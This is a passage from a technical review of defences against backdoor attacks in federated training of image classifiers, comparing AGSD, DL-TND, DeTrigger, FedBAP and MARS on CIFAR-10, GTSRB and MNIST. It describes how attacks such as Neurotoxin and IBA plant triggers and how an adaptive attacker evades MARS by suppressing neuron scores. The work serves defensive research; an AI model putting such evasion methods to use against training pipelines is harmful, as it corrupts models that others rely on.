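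But the threshold applies to each class separately. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the mean. If the sizes were drawn independently from a normal distribution, the rule would flag a clean ten-class model about 21% of the time and a clean 43-class model about 63% of the time. Real sizes can't be negative, so very low values are rarer than in a normal distribution.

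In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models stayed below 2. On GTSRB, the search recovered a mask of size 14.7 for a 16-pixel trigger. For two face-recognition models with much larger triggers, the masks were only 9% and 16% of the trigger's size and lay in a different part of the image. The smallest change that produces the target class can therefore look very different from the attacker's trigger, which is encouraging for methods that don't know the trigger.

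Wang, Yao and colleagues also tried a signal similar to adversarial bias, checking whether a model's errors on unperturbed images are biased towards the infected class. This consistently failed on their backdoored GTSRB model. Ali and colleagues did find a bias on GTSRB after perturbing the images. The two groups used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that perturbation reveals a bias that ordinary errors do not.

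Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods measuring a trigger's size in pixels miss backdoors whose trigger is a change of style. These methods should have the same difficulty with WaNet, because its warping alters the whole image and no small mask can describe it.

### Whether two perturbations have the same effect

*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) scores perturbations by their similarity instead of their size. For each class $k$, its data-limited TrojanNet detector (DL-TND) computes two kinds of perturbation, each defined by a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse.

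The universal perturbation is a single change applied to all images. It must alter the model's answer on every image outside class $k$ and leave the answer unchanged on images of class $k$. A trigger for class $k$ would do the same, although the search doesn't require the model to classify the altered images as class $k$. The per-image perturbation is a separate change for each image outside class $k$, meant to make the model classify that image as class $k$.

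If $k$ is the target class of a backdoor, both perturbations should use the same shortcut. DL-TND tests this by comparing the network's internal representations, the outputs $r$ of the layer before the final classification. For image $i$, let $x_i^{u}$ be the version with the universal perturbation and $x_i^{s}$ the version with its own:

$$v_i^{(k)} = \cos\left(r(x_i^{u}),\, r(x_i^{s})\right)$$

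The score for class $k$ is a percentile of these similarities across the images, such as the 25th, the median or the 75th. With the median and a threshold of 0.7, DL-TND reports a backdoor if, for at least one class, at least half of the images have a similarity of 0.7 or more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues plot an example in which the similarities for the target class are close to 1 and those for other classes are spread around 0.

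This score may be closer to adversarial bias than it looks. The per-image perturbation always targets class $k$. In a clean model, the universal perturbation can send images to any class, so the two altered images are often classified differently and have different representations. In a backdoored model, the universal perturbation probably sends most images to the target class, so the two representations are similar partly because the class is the same. The same objection applied to Mu and colleagues' feature distances. The score remains just as useful for detection, but a high similarity isn't separate evidence that both perturbations activate the backdoor's neurons.

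Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested 85 backdoored and 85 clean networks of three architectures, trained on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and a nine-class subset of ImageNet. The triggers were small shapes or watermarks added to 10% to 12% of the training images. DL-TND used five images per class, or two per class for GTSRB. The table shows how many networks each method classified correctly.

| Method and threshold | Backdoored models | Clean models |
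|---|---|---|
| DL-TND, fixed threshold of 0.7 | 82 of 85 | 84 of 85 |
| DL-TND, outlier rule | 74 of 85 | 67 of 85 |
| Neural Cleanse, outlier rule | 48 of 85 | 54 of 85 |

The comparison between the first and last rows favors DL-TND, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold of 0.7 by hand. With the outlier rule that Neural Cleanse uses, DL-TND still does better, but it wrongly flags 18 clean models instead of one. The results aren't extremely sensitive to the threshold, since any value from 0.54 to 0.896 detected more than 76% of the backdoored models and cleared more than 82% of the clean ones. A federated server would still have to find such a range for its own architecture and data.

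### Weak backdoors and fixed thresholds

Most of these networks had strong backdoors, with attack success rates of at least 98.6%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with weaker backdoors by using fewer poisoned images. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

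| Poisoned training images | Average attack success rate | AUC of DL-TND |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 0.99 |
| 1% | 82% | 0.95 |
| 0.7% | 65% | 0.91 |
| 0.5% | 30% | 0.82 |

This bears on premise 4, which requires a backdoor to be visible after a single round of local training. A malicious client that poisons a quarter of its data may return a strongly backdoored model after one round, but it could instead poison fewer images and build up the backdoor over several rounds. If the backdoor's success rate were 30%, DL-TND would rank a clean model above a backdoored one in nearly a fifth of comparisons. The experiment used fully trained networks, so a weak backdoor in a single update could be easier or harder to detect than in this experiment.

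Gradual attacks are a problem for any fixed threshold. In the early rounds, malicious updates carry a weak signal and may pass. If enough pass, the global model acquires the backdoor. Clean updates may then exceed the threshold too, and the server would begin to reject honest clients.

AGSD has no fixed threshold, because it only compares clients within a round. If a backdoor in the global model changes the spread of every update by the same amount $a$, the softmax cancels it:

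$$\frac{e^{\sigma_i + a}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_k + a}} = \frac{e^{\sigma_i}}{\sum_k e^{\sigma_k}}$$

The same holds for the pooled confidence. Only differences between clients affect the ranking.

Averaging a score over a cluster also makes a weak signal more reliable. Suppose the score follows a normal distribution with the same variance for clean and backdoored updates. An AUC of 0.82 then means that the mean scores of clean and backdoored updates are about 1.3 standard deviations apart. In a round with five clean and five backdoored updates, if the clustering separates them perfectly, the clean cluster would have the better average about 98% of the time. With one backdoored update among ten, the figure would be about 89%. These figures assume independent errors. Updates in the same cluster are similar, so their errors probably don't average out this well.

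Ranking updates by score doesn't help when backdoored and clean updates have the same scores. Ali and colleagues argue that AGSD inherently opposes backdoor attacks because stronger backdoors produce a stronger signal. But this also means an attacker can use a weaker backdoor to reduce the chance of detection. Whether this works depends on how quickly clean training erases the small changes that get past detection, which the DL-TND experiment can't test because it has no training rounds.

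### Locating the trigger from gradients

*DeTrigger* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2024) uses input gradients to reconstruct the trigger in a federated setting. For each submitted model and each possible target class, the server computes how the pixels of its validation images would have to change for the model to predict that class. It averages these gradients over the images, which should leave the pattern they have in common. It then keeps the positions with large values as a mask, places the pattern on the images, and repeats the calculation to refine the pattern.

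To reduce the influence of details specific to single images, DeTrigger divides the model's scores by a "temperature" of 5 before turning them into probabilities. This gives unlikely classes more influence on the gradient. For example, if two wrong classes score 5 and 10 below the true class, the first is normally $e^5 \approx 148$ times as probable as the second, but only $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as probable at a temperature of 5. A similar step might help AGSD, where the target class has little influence if its initial probability is low.

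The server next measures how concentrated each candidate trigger $g$ is by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

$$TV(g) = \sum_{i,j}\left(|g_{i+1,j} - g_{i,j}| + |g_{i,j+1} - g_{i,j}|\right)$$

A compact patch has a lower value than scattered noise. If the value falls below a threshold, which the server sets by image size, DeTrigger treats the model as suspicious. It then pastes the candidate trigger onto validation images and checks whether the model's answers change to the suspected class. It also uses triggers that pass this check to test the remaining models. These tests matter because differences between clients' data put some clean updates below the threshold and some backdoored ones above it.

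When DeTrigger detects a backdoored update, it sets the weights that respond most strongly to the trigger to zero and includes the pruned model in the average, rather than discarding the update. Lee and colleagues justify this with an MNIST experiment in which only the five attackers, out of ten clients, had images of the digits 7 to 9. Excluding the attackers cut attack success from 50% to 2%, but accuracy on those three digits fell from 90% to 38%. AGSD could lose accuracy in the same way, since it rejects whole clusters.

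In another small experiment, they trained five clean and five backdoored clients on MNIST with a three-layer network and averaged the input gradients over ten ordinary images. The trigger, four white bars, was visible in the gradients of the backdoored models. This is the most direct evidence for premise 2 in federated updates, because the images contained no trigger. The result may depend on the small network, though, which is closer than a ResNet-18 to the linear models that Mu and colleagues' theorem covers. When Lee and colleagues used a ResNet-18 on larger photographs, the pattern was much less clear.

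The main tests had 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, with classes distributed unevenly across clients. Ten clients took part in each round. Most tests used a network with two convolutional layers. The defence reduced attack success by up to 98.9%, on CIFAR-100, with little effect on ordinary accuracy. It blocked about 60% of the attack with one validation image and did clearly better with ten.

Checking 50 clients took about 0.7 seconds per round, while Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long, or roughly three minutes. Over 500 rounds, the totals would be about six minutes and 25 hours. All the attacks used patches, which suit both the reconstruction and the concentration test. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could avoid detection by choosing a trigger with high total variation, and suggest adjusting the threshold in response.

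### Training clients to ignore the trigger

*FedBAP* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moves the perturbations from the server to the clients. Halfway through training, each client runs a search similar to Neural Cleanse on the global model and keeps the smallest mask that sends at least 90% of images to some class. The server averages the clients' masks and keeps the pixels where the average is at least 0.5. Each client then looks for a pattern within this mask that changes the network's internal representation as much as possible.

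From then on, clients add this pattern to their own images and train the model to classify them correctly. This should teach the model to ignore whatever appears in that part of the image. As the model adapts, the loss on these images falls and training on them has less effect, so the server gives it more weight.

FedBAP repairs the model without flagging any update, and the server averages malicious updates with clean ones. An advantage over AGSD is that the server needs only averages of the masks, losses and updates, so FedBAP could probably work with secure aggregation. The repair relies on honest clients, since a malicious client can skip the extra training or report a false loss.

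The standard tests had 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and ten participants per round. The table gives average attack success over the last 20 rounds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with slightly uneven client data. LP concentrates the backdoor in a few layers, and A3FL keeps adapting its trigger to the global model. FLIP is an earlier defence that also trains clients on reconstructed triggers.

| Defence | BadNets | LP | A3FL |
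|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 91.3% | 100% |
| FLIP | 4.4% | 8.6% | 100% |
| FedBAP | 1.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |

FedBAP also raised clean accuracy under the BadNets attack from 86% to 90%. Yan and colleagues attribute such gains to more robust training, but clients made ten passes through their data per round in addition to the usual two. A fair comparison would give the undefended model the same amount of training.

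Their ablation casts doubt on how much the adversarial pattern contributes. When they replaced it with a random pattern in the same mask, attack success rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. When they removed the adjustable weight, attack success rose to 97%. The method seems to depend on finding the right place in the image and training hard enough there. That works for a patch in a fixed position, but not for a warped image, which has no such place.

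The step by which the server increases the weight also needs tuning. With 40% malicious clients and the A3FL attack, the backdoor returned at steps smaller than 3, while steps of 4 hurt accuracy. Yan and colleagues used a step of 1 by default, 1.5 for LP and 3 for A3FL in tests with more attackers, but choosing the step this way requires knowing the attack, and a server may not have that information.

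### Scores from the weights alone

A server can also avoid images altogether. Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, estimate how strongly each neuron could respond to a trigger without perturbing anything. For neuron $k$ in layer $l$, they bound the change that a trigger $\tau$ causes in its output $F_k$:

$$|F_k(x) - F_k(x+\tau)| \leq L_k \left(\prod_{i<l} L_i\right)\|\tau\|$$

Each $L$ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which that part of the network can magnify a change in its input. For a simple neuron, $L_k$ is the length of its weight vector. MARS uses only $L_k$ because the other factors are the same for all neurons in a layer. But MARS ultimately compares clients' models, and the other factors can differ between them. The bound also covers every possible change of a given size, so a neuron may score highly because it responds to a harmless feature.

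MARS takes the highest 5% of scores in each layer and groups the clients into two clusters by the distribution of these scores. It keeps the cluster with the lower scores, regardless of its size. Unlike AGSD, it can also keep both clusters, which it does if the distance between them is below 0.03.

In tests with four attackers among 20 participants per round, MARS caught every backdoored update from three types of attack and rejected no clean ones on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. One of these attacks, 3DFed, uses feedback from the global model to adapt its updates. BackdoorIndicator, a defence that tests updates with unrelated images, caught none of the 3DFed attackers. MARS also identified every attacker when 95% of clients were malicious. The reported attack success rate under MARS was about 10% on CIFAR-10, the rate expected from a clean model, because Wan and colleagues include images that already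 belong to the target class. They compared MARS with nine other methods, but not with AGSD.

However, an attacker who knows how MARS works can defeat it. When malicious clients added a large enough penalty on their neurons' scores during training, their scores fell below those of clean clients. MARS then accepted all the malicious updates and rejected nearly all the clean ones. Wan and colleagues restored the defence by keeping the larger cluster instead, which worked because 16 of the 20 participants were honest. With that change, MARS again depends on an honest majority in each round.

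## Tests in federated training with even and uneven client data

When all clients hold a similar mix of classes, AGSD keeps backdoors almost entirely out of the shared model with a small loss of accuracy. Its developers found this in tests on three image datasets with 45% of clients malicious, where most of the defences they compared it with failed. When each client holds mostly one class, AGSD still blocks the backdoor in most runs, but the shared model can end up learning almost nothing.

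These tests run the whole defence at once, so they give little evidence of how much the perturbed images contribute. They also do not show whether AGSD loses accuracy on uneven data because it accepts a few backdoored updates or because it misclassifies honest clients as attackers.

### Setup and stopping rule

Ali and colleagues use their default setting, in which 45 of the 100 clients are malicious, ten clients take part in each round, and a quarter of each malicious client's data is poisoned. The 50 held-out images come from the clients' dataset in the standard version of AGSD and from a different dataset in the OOD version. The model is a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB.

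The tests use four standard attacks. Two simply train on images with a trigger, which is visible in one attack and invisible in the other. Neurotoxin places the backdoor in weights that honest updates rarely change, so that later training doesn't erase it. The Irreversible Backdoor Attack (IBA) optimises its trigger against the current model and keeps the malicious updates close to clean ones.

Training stops early if test accuracy hasn't improved for a set number of rounds (the "patience", 100 by default for GTSRB). The server then restores the weights with the best accuracy. Each published ASR therefore comes from a single round, and a backdoor that comes and goes may be absent in that round. Dao and colleagues avoid this problem in BackFed by averaging ASR over the last 30 rounds of an attack and also reporting its highest value.

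### Results with evenly distributed data

The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent. Multi-Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to their neighbours, and Flame clusters the updates and keeps the largest group.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | Multi-Krum | Flame | AGSD | AGSD (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 64 / 97 | 72 / 29 | 71 / 89 | 71 / 6 | 71 / 7 |
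| CIFAR-10, invisible trigger | 67 / 100 | 73 / 3 | 71 / 50 | 70 / 2 | 70 / 2 |
| CIFAR-10, Neurotoxin | 69 / 73 | 69 / 97 | 43 / 90 | 71 / 5 | 71 / 4 |
| CIFAR-10, IBA | 73 / 73 | 73 / 6 | 73 / 42 | 70 / 9 | 71 / 6 |
| GTSRB, visible trigger | 90 / 100 | 91 / 92 | 51 / 46 | 91 / 5 | 89 / 0 |
| GTSRB, invisible trigger | 92 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 42 / 0 | 88 / 8 | 89 / 0 |
| GTSRB, Neurotoxin | 89 / 100 | 1 / 1 | 89 / 100 | 89 / 0 | 90 / 2 |
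| GTSRB, IBA | 76 / 91 | 88 / 93 | 87 / 99 | 88 / 0 | 87 / 0 |

On MNIST, all four attacks had a success rate of 0% against AGSD, and the model's accuracy was 98% or 99%. Without any attack, accuracy with AGSD was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on GTSRB, compared with 74% and 93% for plain averaging.

A model with no backdoor can still have an ASR of a few per cent because of ordinary classification errors. A clean CIFAR-10 model with 71% accuracy misclassifies 29% of images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the model assigns about 3% of images from other classes to the target class. Most of AGSD's ASRs on CIFAR-10 are close to this level.

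Ali and colleagues compared AGSD with six other defences against four attacks, which gives 24 combinations per dataset for the other defences. On GTSRB, the ASR was above 50% in 15 of these and clean accuracy was 51% or lower in the other nine, so no competing defence produced a model that was both usable and reasonably safe. MESAS, for example, had an ASR of 0% against three attacks, but its accuracy never exceeded 30%. Ali and colleagues note that MESAS works well when honest clients are always in the majority.

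The results on CIFAR-10 are less one-sided. Multi-Krum had about the same ASR as AGSD against the invisible trigger and IBA, and slightly higher accuracy, although Neurotoxin defeated Multi-Krum. The paper's statement that only AGSD resists IBA is therefore wrong for CIFAR-10. The paper also reports only one value for each setting, with no measure of variation between runs, so differences of two or three points mean little.

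### More malicious clients

Ali and colleagues also varied the share of malicious clients from 1% to 85%. AGSD's accuracy fell as the share rose, which they attribute to the smaller amount of clean data. At 85%, the 15 remaining honest clients together hold about 5,900 of GTSRB's 39,000 training images. ASR stayed below 15% throughout, rising slightly only at high shares of malicious clients.

The result at 85% is good evidence for the trust history. The probability that all ten sampled clients are malicious is

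$$\frac{\binom{85}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx 0.18$$

In nearly a fifth of rounds, both clusters contain only malicious updates, and AGSD has to select one of them. Only the requirement of a positive trust history can prevent this, not the clustering or the trust index, and it evidently did so most of the time. With 45% malicious clients, a round with only malicious updates occurs about once in 5,400 rounds.

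When 65% of clients were malicious, accuracy dropped sharply in one run, but the drop didn't recur when Ali and colleagues repeated the experiment several times. They suspect that training occasionally becomes unstable when most clients are malicious.

Other settings affected ASR less. ASR on GTSRB stayed at 0% when the server sampled up to 40 clients per round and when attackers multiplied their updates by up to five. Dividing the updates into as many as six clusters instead of two raised ASR very slightly on CIFAR-10 and made no clear difference on GTSRB.

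### Which part of AGSD does the work

AGSD's clustering, trust index and trust history all affect which updates get into the model. Ali and colleagues credit all three for the results, but they report no run with any one of them removed. The comparison with Flame can't replace such a run, because Flame also clusters the updates differently.

In the GTSRB run where the trust indices reversed around round 80, the trust index alone would have let the backdoor in, and only the attackers' negative histories prevented this. AGSD accepted no updates during these rounds, so the global model presumably stayed the same. This may be why the reversal lasted several rounds, since each new group of clients started from the same weights that had produced the wrong ranking.

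The history can't replace the trust index, though, because the history is built from past trust indices and cluster selections. If the trust index were no better than chance, the history would accumulate errors instead of correcting them. The low ASR is therefore evidence that the server chose the right cluster in most rounds.

The server may not need adversarial perturbations to choose correctly. A malicious client relabels a quarter of its images as the target class, so its model might favour that class on ordinary images too. Calculating the same trust index on the 50 held-out images without perturbing them would be a useful control. Neural Cleanse reports no reliable bias of this kind in the ordinary errors of a fully trained GTSRB model, which suggests that perturbation helps. But updates in the middle of federated training may behave differently.

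Another useful test would keep AGSD's clustering and history but select the larger cluster. With 45% malicious clients, the larger cluster would often be the wrong one, so the test would show how much the trust index adds. With 10% malicious clients, this rule might work about as well as AGSD, and then the server would have little reason to hold any images.

### Results with unevenly distributed data

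Including honest clients with skewed data directly tests premise 3, that clean updates show no similar pull towards one class. A client whose training images are mostly of speed-limit signs may return a model that favours speed limits on perturbed images, just as a backdoored model favours the target class.

Ali and colleagues describe the skew by $\alpha$, the fraction of a class's training images that goes to one particular group of clients, so a larger $\alpha$ means more uneven data. At $\alpha = 0.9$, this group holds 90% of the class and the other clients share the remaining 10%. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent for the visible trigger on GTSRB.

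| Skew $\alpha$ | No defence | Multi-Krum | Flame | AGSD | AGSD (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 92 / 100 | 86 / 0 | 86 / 0 |
| 0.3 | 94 / 100 | 93 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 89 / 0 | 88 / 3 |
| 0.5 | 94 / 99 | 94 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 87 / 0 | 37 / 0 |
| 0.7 | 91 / 99 | 93 / 100 | 92 / 96 | 9 / 2 | 54 / 45 |
| 0.9 | 6 / 0 | 6 / 23 | 88 / 99 | 14 / 0 | 7 / 0 |

Up to $\alpha = 0.3$, AGSD blocks the attack and loses about five to seven points of accuracy compared with plain averaging. At 0.5, the standard version still works, but the OOD version's accuracy is only 37%. At 0.7, the standard version's accuracy falls to 9%, and the OOD version has an ASR of 45%, the highest that Ali and colleagues recorded against AGSD. Flame's accuracy stays at or above 88% throughout, but the backdoor works against it almost every time.

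The last row is weak evidence about AGSD because plain averaging also fails there, with an accuracy of 6%, about what a model would get by assigning every image to the largest class in the test set. The results also don't change steadily with skew. The OOD version did better at 0.7 than at 0.5, and the standard version did better at 0.9 than at 0.7, which suggests large variation between runs.

Ali and colleagues also tested AGSD on another kind of uneven data, which they took from the MESAS paper and call "intra-client". The standard version of AGSD reached 89% accuracy with an ASR of 0%, while the OOD version reached 86% with an ASR of 22%. AGSD can thus handle some kinds of unevenness without losing much accuracy.

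### Backdoored updates that slip through

Ali and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on backdoored updates that AGSD occasionally accepts. In their plot of a run with the OOD version at $\alpha = 0.5$, AGSD accepted a backdoored update at round 38 and accuracy dropped. It then rejected attackers' updates for several rounds before accepting another at round 55. The server reached its patience limit at round 62. In their view, training is steadier with Flame and similar defences because these accept backdoored updates all the time.

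The plot also shows how much the stopping rule matters. This run had a high ASR at round 38, but the results table lists its ASR as 0% because the server went back to earlier weights. The same rule may partly explain the low accuracy. A run with a patience of 100 rounds can't stop at round 62, so this one must have used a shorter patience, perhaps the 50 rounds used in some other experiments. In that case, the best accuracy occurred around round 12. The 37% would then show only that training hadn't improved on an early peak, and a longer run might have recovered.

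The explanation fits the standard version at $\alpha = 0.7$ less well. Since the server restores the best weights, 9% should be the highest accuracy of the run. If AGSD had accepted good updates in most rounds and backdoored ones only occasionally, accuracy should have risen well above 9% between the backdoored rounds. It seems more likely that AGSD accepted few useful updates.

Elsewhere in the paper, Ali and colleagues argue almost the opposite. They say that for IBA on evenly distributed data, AGSD trains faster and more steadily than other defences because it rejects backdoored updates, which make training unstable. Both statements could be true if backdoored updates disturb training more when they are occasional than when they are regular, but Ali and colleagues don't test this.

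### Honest clients that look malicious

The alternative explanation is that AGSD misclassifies honest updates as backdoored. A simplified calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that GTSRB's 43 classes are the same size and that each has its own group of clients. That group receives a share $\alpha$ of the class's images, and the rest are spread evenly over the other groups. A share $\alpha$ of an honest client's images then belongs to its main class. A malicious client with the same mix of images relabels a random quarter of them, which moves some from its main class to the target class.

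Suppose each model's predictions on perturbed images have the same class proportions as its training labels. The table gives the share of predictions in the most common class and the spread $\sigma$ that AGSD would measure.

| Skew $\alpha$ | Largest share, honest | Largest share, malicious | Spread, honest | Spread, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 27% | 0.148 | 0.136 |
| 0.3 | 30% | 26% | 0.136 | 0.126 |
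| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 0.118 | 0.111 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 53% | 0.093 | 0.091 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 68% | 0.055 | 0.061 |

At low skew, the malicious client's labels are more one-sided than the honest client's. At high skew, poisoning makes the malicious client's labels more varied, because it gives the client two common classes instead of one. In a round with five honest and five malicious clients, all of whose models make nearly certain predictions, the trust index would favour the honest clients at $\alpha = 0.3$ but the malicious ones at $\alpha = 0.5$.

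Real backdoored updates should be easier to detect than the calculation suggests, because the backdoor adds its own pull towards the target class. On evenly distributed data, Ali and colleagues report a spread near zero for the visible trigger. The ranking would therefore probably reverse only at a higher skew, or only in some rounds. But repeated reversals would damage the trust history, since honest clients would lose points each time and could fall below zero. The server would then exclude them even in rounds where it selected the right cluster.

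Other research supports the point that defences confuse skewed data with attacks. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) observe in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* that uneven data make honest clients' parameters differ more, which makes malicious clients harder to tell from honest ones with skewed data. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning* about the length and direction of updates. Both papers are about defences that compare updates with each other, as AGSD's clustering does, rather than about scores based on perturbed images.

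However, rejecting honest updates doesn't always reduce accuracy much. In rounds without malicious clients, Dao and colleagues found that Flame rejected 39% of updates but still reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging. Accuracy fell to 61% with BackdoorIndicator, which rejected 99% of updates. The effect probably depends on whose updates the server rejects as well as how many. If the server keeps excluding the clients that hold most of one class, the model may never learn that class.

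*Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening for Robust Semi-Decentralized Federated Learning under Label-Flipping Attacks* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for attackers who mislabel data without using a trigger. Giving suspicious clients less weight reduced their influence without excluding them. Rejecting the worst updates contained the attack more reliably but lowered performance when the clients' data were very uneven.

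### Experiments that could separate the explanations

When AGSD selects the wrong cluster, it accepts backdoored updates and rejects clean ones, so either error could cause the dips in accuracy after a backdoor gets in.

The simplest way to test whether backdoored updates cause the low accuracy at $\alpha = 0.7$ would be to run AGSD on the same skewed data without attackers. Backdoored updates would be the likely cause if accuracy returned to about 90%, and could be ruled out if it stayed near 9%. Ali and colleagues report attack-free accuracy only for evenly distributed data. They also report how many backdoored updates AGSD accepts, but not how many honest ones it rejects.

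The attack-free run would need a control, because AGSD always discards one of its two clusters. With strongly skewed data, averaging about five clients instead of ten may be enough to make training fail, whichever clients the server keeps. Plain averaging fails with ten clients at $\alpha = 0.9$, and it could fail at 0.7 with only five. Running plain averaging with five random honest clients per round would show whether choosing clients by the trust index is worse than choosing them at random.

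A third run could keep the attackers and AGSD's selection but delete any backdoored update just before the final average. Researchers can do this in a simulation because they know which clients are malicious. If accuracy recovered, Ali and colleagues' explanation would be right.

### The same defence in different benchmarks

The reported performance of other defences varies greatly between studies, so AGSD's advantage over them depends on which study is used. The table gives ASR on CIFAR-10 for backdoors triggered by a small visible patch. The third study, *Defending the Edge* (2025), proposes its own defence and uses evenly distributed data for these results.

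| Defence | Ali and colleagues | Dao and colleagues | *Defending the Edge* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 58% | 94% |
| Multi-Krum | 29% | 12% | 88% |
| Flame | 89% | 84% | 12% |

Multi-Krum ranks far ahead of Flame in the first two studies but behind it in the third. Some of the difference comes from the setup. Dao and colleagues give Multi-Krum the number of malicious updates in each round, which a real server wouldn't have. They also use 10% malicious clients instead of 45%, start the attack after the model has converged, and make the clients' data uneven by drawing each client's class mix from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.5. Like AGSD's parameter, this one is called $\alpha$, but smaller values here mean more uneven data, so their 0.5 isn't comparable with AGSD's.

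In BackFed, Flame caught only 11.5% of the malicious updates, even though attackers almost never outnumber honest clients in a round when 10% of clients are malicious. This weakens the idea that existing defences fail mainly because attackers are sometimes in the majority.

Detection rates also depend on the dataset, so a ranking of defenses based on one or two datasets can easily reverse on another. On CIFAR-10, DeepSight caught 10% of the malicious updates from the patch attack and Multi-Krum caught 83%. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing, DeepSight caught 94% and Multi-Krum caught 26%.

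Errors in published code add to the uncertainty. Dao and colleagues report that most attack implementations add the trigger after normalising the image, although a real attacker would have to add it before. One attack, A3FL, became much less effective when they corrected its code, which had used an impossible range of pixel values.

### IBA as a hard case for any filter

The results for IBA differ the most. Multi-Krum held it to 6% on CIFAR-10 in the tests by Ali and colleagues. In BackFed, IBA reached 100% against Multi-Krum and all the other detection methods.

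Dao and colleagues also found that IBA's trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before any client had sent a poisoned update. IBA optimises the trigger against the global model, so it works partly as an ordinary adversarial perturbation, which needs no backdoor. Even if a defence rejected every malicious update, the trigger could still reach an ASR of up to 60%.

AGSD's ASR of 6% to 9% against IBA is therefore surprisingly low. The version of IBA that Ali and colleagues used was probably weaker, which would also explain why it reached an ASR of only 73% against an undefended server. AGSD might still keep a stronger version's backdoored updates out of the model, but it couldn't stop the trigger from working as a perturbation.

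### AGSD measured against later recommendations

BackFed doesn't include AGSD, so it can't confirm the results of Ali and colleagues.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed how 183 papers on backdoor defences test their methods. The nine venues they covered don't include ACSAC, the conference where AGSD appeared, but their criteria also apply to AGSD. Only about 58% of the defences consider an attacker who knows the defence, and about 5% report running time. AGSD's paper does both and also reports accuracy without an attack, so it is more thorough than most in these respects.

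AGSD's three datasets all have small images and at most 43 classes. Such narrow testing is a common weakness in the field. More than 73% of the defences rely on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and ResNets are the most common models. When Abad and colleagues ran 15 defences on harder data, many that worked on MNIST failed on ImageNet, either leaving the backdoor active or destroying the model's accuracy.

Abad and colleagues also repeated one experiment ten times for each defence. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but ASR varied widely for more than half. AGSD's ASR was low in all 24 runs of the standard tests, counting both versions, which is too consistent to be luck. The skewed-data results are much less reliable because they vary erratically and each setting was run only once.

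### Trust scores in intrusion detection

In *When Does Trust Help?*, Tusar and Sazid (2026) test several defences that compare clients with a trusted reference. They don't test AGSD, and they use network traffic instead of images. They remove several flaws that can make a defence look better than it is. For example, they don't use test data to scale the inputs, and they keep the server's trusted data separate from the clients' data. They also repeat each experiment with six random seeds.

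A strong trigger defeated every defence on two of the three datasets, with an ASR of at least 93%. On the third, the trust-based defences reduced ASR from 99.9% to between 40% and 59%. On one dataset, the best defence lowered ASR from 40% to 10% for a weak trigger, but no defence helped once the trigger was four times as strong. AGSD's developers argue that stronger backdoors are easier to catch because they produce a stronger signal. In this study they were harder to catch, although the defences compare ordinary outputs and features instead of responses to perturbed inputs.

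Giving the defence the attacker's trigger reduced the attack success rate from 49% to 12%, and Tusar and Sazid think this kind of knowledge explains many earlier successes. AGSD never sees the trigger, so it doesn't have this advantage.

Results on skewed data were mixed for defences that probe the clients' models. The researchers tried to rebuild one such defence, P4P, but it classified traffic no better than undefended training. They suspect that it excluded honest clients with unusual data, though they also blame missing details in the published description. Their own method, RepGuard, also probes the models, and it had its largest advantage in the most uneven setting. The attack success rate there was 48% with RepGuard, 86% with an older trust-based defence and 100% with no defence. Classification was about equally good in all three cases.

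RepGuard also trains a model on the server's own data and mixes it into every average. Without this step, its ASR rose from 49% to 71% in a separate test, although results varied a lot between seeds. AGSD uses its 50 held-out images only to test updates. Training on them as well might keep its model from drifting when the server selects the wrong cluster, but RepGuard uses far more images, at least 1,024.

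## Small held-out sets and images from another distribution

AGSD needs images to perturb, but a federated server may have very few or no images that resemble the clients' data. Ali and colleagues report that ten images were enough to stop a visible-trigger backdoor. Their results were about as good with images from an unrelated dataset (OOD data), as long as all clients held a similar mix of classes.

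Both findings come from favourable cases. Ten images can reveal a backdoor that makes the model assign nearly every perturbed image to one class, but they would often miss a backdoor that affects only 20% of them. Clean models can also favour one class when tested on images unlike their training data, and using more of these images doesn't remove that bias.

### Ten to 1,000 images

Ali and colleagues ran AGSD with 10, 50, 100, 500 and 1,000 held-out images on both GTSRB and CIFAR-10. They found it robust to the size of the set, and even ten images, which are 0.02% of the training data on CIFAR-10, were enough to guide the selection well.

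They explain this by noting that updates backdoored with the visible trigger, the only one they used in this test, gave almost the same answer to every perturbed image. A clean ten-class model that spread its answers at random would give ten identical answers about once in a billion tries, so ten images are plenty against such an attack. The result may not hold for the invisible trigger, Neurotoxin or IBA, which they did not test this way and which may produce a weaker bias.

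### Sampling error when the bias is weaker

Suppose a backdoored update puts a share $p_b$ of perturbed images in the target class and a clean one puts a share $p_c$ there. If the server tests each update on $n$ independent images, the gap between them, measured in standard errors, is

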